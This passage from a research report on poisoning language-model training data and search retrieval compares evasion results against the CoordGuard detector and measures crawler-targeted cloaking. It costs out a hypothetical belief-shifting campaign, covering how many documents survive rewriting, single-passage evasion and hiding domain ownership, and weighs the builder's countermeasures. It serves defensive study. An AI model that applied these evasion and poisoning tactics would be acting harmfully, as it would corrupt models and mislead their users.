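| Poison | What had to survive | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|---|
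| Belief manipulation | The claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |
| Backdoor for harmful requests | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Gibberish backdoor | The trigger and the random characters | 1.2% |
| Backdoor that repeats the prompt | The repeated text | 1.0% |

The harmful answers in the second row survived in 70.0% of documents, but without the trigger they no longer form a backdoor. About three of 250 gibberish documents would survive rewriting intact, so an attacker would need around 20,800 for 250 to survive. For a claim written in ordinary prose, 380 would be enough. Rewriting therefore works well against crude backdoors but poorly against a campaign like the water-filter one.

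Rewriting the training data protects a model only if the builder trains on the rewritten text alone, not on a mixture with the originals. It is also expensive. At $0.10 per million tokens, rewriting the 8 trillion tokens left in the *Olmo 3* pipeline would cost $800,000. Rewriting also replaces rare phrases, so a builder who wants to search for shared wording has to do so before rewriting.

### Meaning

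An attacker who changes the wording still has to make the same point. Li and colleagues tested whether attackers could hide this repetition from their detector, CoordGuard, which removes groups of search results that resemble both each other and the question. Some attackers knew CoordGuard's score, and they produced several candidate passages and chose those that scored low. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer when CoordGuard was in its strictest mode and at least one planted passage had still reached the model.

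| Attack | No defence | With CoordGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Passages chosen for a low score | 58.8% | 21.9% |
| Passages chosen for a low score and for fooling the model | 74% | 23% |
| Passages written to be less alike | Not reported | 29.0% |
| Passages that give different reasons for the same answer | 67.8% | 14.4% |

Attackers who knew the score lowered it by only four or five points, from 0.86 to 0.81, probably because a passage has to resemble the question to appear in the search results. Documents in a training set don't have to resemble a question, so the result is too optimistic for a crawl. The researchers also did not test an attacker who optimised passages directly against the complete defended system.

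The detector's milder modes, which spare more legitimate passages, were easier to evade. One mode acted only when a search scored higher than 95% of harmless searches. Against attackers who knew the score, it acted on 13% of attacks instead of 33%, and about half of the attacks succeeded.

CoordGuard still found a group in 94.5% of cases where the passages gave different reasons for the same answer, and in 94.4% of cases where each passage supported a different wrong answer. It therefore seems to group passages by subject rather than by claim, so in a crawl it would put the campaign's pages together with the 750 honest ones.

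The best way around CoordGuard was to plant a single passage, which often forms no group. In a controlled comparison, one planted passage succeeded 21.3% of the time against the defence, and three succeeded 8.1% of the time. Without the defence, the figures were 48.4% and 57.8%, so an attacker who plants one passage instead of three succeeds about nine points less often where there is no defence. An attacker poisoning training data can't rely on a single document, because one is far too few to plant a backdoor or shift a belief.

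### Links and ownership traces

Search spammers have long had to hide the connections between their sites. Wang, Der and colleagues (2014), in *Search + Seizure*, followed sellers of counterfeit luxury goods for eight months. The sellers ran "doorway" pages that ranked well in searches and forwarded visitors to a store. Some doorways gained their rank by linking to one another, which leaves a pattern in the link graph. But most were on hacked sites, which already had a good reputation and trace back to innocent owners. The researchers attributed 58% of the poisoned search results to 52 campaigns, but those campaigns accounted for only 11% of the stores.

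A poisoner doesn't need such links. Avoiding them only adds the work of finding a separate way for the crawler to reach each of the 100 new domains.

Separating the ownership traces costs more. A new domain costs a few dollars, according to Wang and colleagues. At an assumed $10 a year each, the water-filter actor's 150 domains would cost $1,500 a year, ignoring any premium for the 50 lapsed ones. Separate hosting at $5 a month each would add $9,000 a year. Generating 65 harmless pages per domain to surround the documents would take about 10 million tokens, or $50 at the price assumed earlier for a strong model.

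The actor could spend less by using shared hosting, where a matching IP address is only weak evidence that two sites have the same operator. Keeping 150 sets of accounts, templates and registrations separate for months is harder, since a single reused account number can reveal the connection. No study here measures how often careful operators make such mistakes. Investigators publish the cases they solve, so the public record mostly covers careless operators.

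### Domain age and timing

An attacker can age a new domain by waiting. For the water-filter actor, another year would cost about $1,500 in domain fees, plus hosting. Attackers can avoid the wait by using lapsed domains or other people's sites.

One counterfeit store moved to its second domain at the end of June 2014, before the first was seized on 11 July, so the seizure caused no interruption. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the seller had moved because of the risk of seizure, but other campaigns clearly had spare domains ready.

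Spreading publication over several months takes a poisoner almost no extra money or effort, but search spammers work in bursts. Wang and colleagues found that the shortest period containing 60% of a campaign's poisoned results averaged 51 days. A poisoning campaign run at that pace would appear in two or three monthly crawls, where a builder might notice the cluster. An actor who needs to influence a model before a particular election or product launch may have to risk being noticed, but the water-filter actor has no such deadline.

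### Cloaking

A site can also show a crawler one page and a human visitor another, which is called cloaking. The site usually recognises the crawler by the name it sends with each request (the User-Agent) or by its network address. Search spammers use cloaking to show search engines text that ranks well while visitors see a sales page. A poisoner could use it to show the crawler a false page while visitors, moderators and investigators see something harmless.

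Comparing the two versions sounds simple, but ordinary pages change all the time. Headlines rotate, advertisements differ, and sites test new designs on some of their visitors. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, built a measurement system called Parallax to separate such changes from deliberate ones. It fetches a page several times within a minute or two, under a browser's name and under the names of various crawlers, and keeps everything else about the requests the same. Its main score is

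Δ = min(*d*(*B*₁, *C*), *d*(*B*₂, *C*)) − *d*(*B*₁, *B*₂),

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the first and last copies fetched as a browser and *C* is the copy fetched as a crawler. The difference *d* is one minus the overlap in five-word sequences. If the two browser copies differ by 0.10 and the crawler's copy differs from the closer one by 0.40, the score is 0.30. A second score counts added text. Parallax also fetches a third browser copy at a random point in the sequence and sets its thresholds so that this copy looks altered on no more than about 1% of sites.

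In a test on 1,480 pages, Parallax recovered 97% of the planted differences and flagged no unmodified page. It falsely flagged 0.9% of real sites. A plain comparison with one browser copy flagged 7.2% of sites even when both requests came from the same browser.

Chen and colleagues then ran it in October 2026 on 4,705 of the most popular sites. These are the results for the name of Common Crawl's crawler and three others:

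| Name sent with the request | Refused | Given altered content |
|---|---|---|
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | 25.3% | 3.9% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| An invented research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| The same browser again | 0.2% | 0.9% |

Sites refused CCBot more than six times as often as they served it altered content, and they altered pages for the invented bot nearly as often as for CCBot. Most altered pages were shorter or differently built versions of the same page. Only four sites served text addressed to AI systems that they did not send to browsers. On three of them the text was harmless, such as documentation for coding agents. The fourth, a major news publisher, inserted a bank's sponsored copy.

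These figures don't show that poisoners rarely cloak, because poisoners' domains would not be among the most popular sites. Parallax also could not send requests from Common Crawl's own addresses, so it would miss a site that checks the address before showing its hidden page. For the same reason, the refusal rate for Common Crawl's real crawler is probably lower than 25.3%. Anthropic's own fetcher, for example, received 77% of the pages that had refused an unverified request using its name.

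### Checking a crawl after the fact

A stored crawl contains only the version of a page that the crawler saw. If a builder opens the live page months later and it differs, that is very little evidence of cloaking, because the site may have changed since the crawl. A harmless live page doesn't show that the stored one is harmless either. Reviewers should therefore judge the stored copy, which is also the text the model would train on. A live site's refusal of the request isn't evidence of cloaking, since many ordinary sites do the same.

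A paired fetch is reliable only during the crawl. Parallax made 354,204 requests in about two hours on a 16-core machine. At that rate, two extra browser fetches for each of the 2.14 billion pages in the August 2026 crawl would cost about $19,000 in computing. The extra fetches would also triple the load on the crawled websites, so a crawler would do better to limit them to new or untrusted domains.

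Comparing HTML files would still miss some cloaking. Wang and colleagues found sellers who sent the same HTML to everyone and used a script to lay a store over the page in a visitor's browser. Detecting this requires running a complete browser, which is much slower.

Cloaking also makes an attacker easier to detect. Few sites show crawlers extra text, so a cloaked domain stands out in a paired fetch, while an ordinary gardening site with one false page does not. The water-filter actor has little reason to take that risk unless people are likely to look at the page. Someone who can only post comments on another person's site cannot use cloaking.

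### Does a campaign have to keep something in common?

Even if attackers can weaken every signal, a defender might hope that some connection between their documents has to remain, because documents with nothing in common should have no joint effect. Simple arithmetic supports this. Training on a document pushes the model's parameters in some direction. Suppose each of *n* documents contributes a push of size *c* in the direction the attacker wants and an unrelated push of size *r*. The wanted pushes add up to *nc*, while the unrelated ones largely cancel and add up to about √*n* × *r*. If the documents share no push (*c* = 0), only the unrelated ones remain, and the campaign has no consistent effect.

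But the shared part can be small. With 250 documents, the two totals are equal when *c* is 6% of *r*. The pushes of any two documents would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.004, which is too low to detect by comparing pairs. This simplified calculation ignores the clean documents and doesn't show whether such a weak campaign would change a model. The poison in published experiments had far more in common.

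What a campaign's pages must share depends on its goal. In the backdoor experiments, the documents repeated a trigger and the kind of output that follows it, and both can be rare enough to search for. A belief campaign has to repeat a claim, but the claim may not distinguish it from honest pages that say the same thing. For example, the manufacturer of the water filter might already say that it removes lead, and a search for that claim would then also find every shop that copied the manufacturer's text.

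The indirect poisoning described in *Winter Soldier* weakens the argument further, because the poisoned documents share only the direction in which they push the model. A dataset builder could look for that direction only by computing it with a model similar to the one under attack. Quality filters still catch the jumbled text this method produces, but if someone achieves the same effect with fluent prose, comparing texts will no longer be enough to detect the attack.

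### What happened in web search

Google and the people who spam it have been adapting to each other for more than two decades. *User First Intelligence* (2026) reports that one Google spam update ran from 18 to 21 August 2026 and another began on 24 September.

The most detailed record covers illegal online pharmacies. *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014) used Google results for drug-related searches from 2010 to 2013 to measure the share that were hacked sites forwarding visitors to a pharmacy. In February 2011, Google changed its ranking to demote low-quality pages, and the share fell by 2.3%, but it rose by 15.5% between April and June. Google next removed information that the hacked sites used to decide whom to forward, a change it had announced well in advance, and the share rose again. Overall, it grew from around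 30% of results in late 2010 to nearly 60% in late 2012.

The forwarding then began to decline, after the major browsers had started to encrypt searches by default, which withheld the same information from the hacked sites for most visitors. Leontiadis and colleagues do not claim that encryption caused the decline. Direct links to unlicensed pharmacies became more common at the same time, so some of the spam had only changed form.

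Domain takedowns produced a near stalemate. *Search + Seizure* reports that brand owners seized only 290 of 7,484 counterfeit stores, or 3.9%. Sellers redirected visitors from 187 of the seized stores to new ones, on average within one to two weeks. Seizing a domain cost 50 to 100 times as much as registering one. In one campaign, though, most of the doorways disappeared from the top search results, orders fell, and the stores stopped processing them. Wang and colleagues could not establish whether Google had caused this, but concluded that defenders should act against whole campaigns instead of single sites.

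Attackers don't seem to adapt more than they have to. In *Juice* (2013), Wang, Savage and Voelker report on infiltrating a network of hacked sites that manipulated search results. They describe the network as modest in size, with few sites joining or leaving, and suggest that it faced little pressure. Defenders' results vary widely. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024) counted planted advertising texts in November 2022 and again a year later. The count fell from 6.9 million to 5.1 million on Google, and from about 459,000 to 672 on Bing.

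Narrow measures failed within months, while broader ones sometimes coincided with a lasting drop in attacks or a move by attackers to other methods. The history therefore doesn't support the idea of a permanent stalemate or of a steady rise in attackers' costs.

Training data differs from search in ways that help the dataset builder. A counterfeit seller who relies on search sees orders drop within days and can switch to a spare domain. A poisoner may wait a year for a new model, and if the model doesn't repeat the claim, the poisoner can't tell whether filtering, deduplication or later tuning was responsible. By then the dataset is finished, so a spare domain is useless. However, attackers can privately test drafts against public filters, and a builder who misses a campaign may never find out.

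### Responses that need no detection

A builder can also make poisoning harder without finding any campaign. The table shows how several such measures would affect the water-filter campaign, assuming that all 100 documents on other people's sites are comments and that the 50 lapsed domains are still trusted as much as they were under their previous owners.

| Measure | Documents left, of 250 | What the builder gives up |
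|---|---|---|
| Exclude user comments | 150 | Honest discussion, and whole forums if applied strictly |
| Keep one page in five from untrusted domains | 170 | Most text from small and new sites |
| Hold back domains less than a year old | 150 at first, and up to 250 later | Recent sites |
| Rewrite every page | About 163 that still make the claim | The original wording, and a lot of money |
| Exclude comments and keep one in five from untrusted domains | 70 | Both of the first two losses |

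Excluding comments is probably the easiest measure to justify, because most pages lose little without them. Graf and colleagues found WordPress on 85.2% of the pages with comments, so a program that recognised its layout would cover most of them. A less drastic version gives less weight only to pages where anyone can post without an account. Neither version affects the actor's own domains or articles on sites the actor has broken into.

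A cap on the number of pages per domain would restrain a publisher like the Pravda network, but it does nothing against a campaign that puts one document on each domain. To limit the weight of unknown domains, dataset builders therefore have to trust them less, however few pages each one contributes. Judging by the earlier figures on obscure sites, this would considerably disadvantage honest publishers.

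A delay helps only if the planted text is found or removed in the meantime. On the hacked pharmacy sites that Leontiadis and colleagues followed, the median infection lasted 19 days, and 17% lasted at least six months. A builder who waited six months and kept only text that was still online would have avoided most of that spam. But the study also counted an infection as over when the site had only dropped out of Google's results. Site owners also have more reason to remove a pharmacy than a plausible paragraph about a water filter. Nobody would remove text from the actor's own domains, so a delay there only adds another year of fees for the actor. Holding back all new pages would also exclude about a third of each crawl and leave the training data without recent events.

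In the example, excluding comments and limiting untrusted domains together leave fewer than 100 documents, and 100 were too few to plant a gibberish backdoor. The two measures should also weaken an attempt to shift a belief. The actor could respond by buying more domains, but getting 250 documents through both measures with the same mix of new and lapsed domains would take about 540 domains instead of 150. At the prices assumed here, that raises the yearly cost from about $10,500 to $37,500. A company or a government could easily pay this, but it would also have to hide the common ownership of more than three times as many domains.
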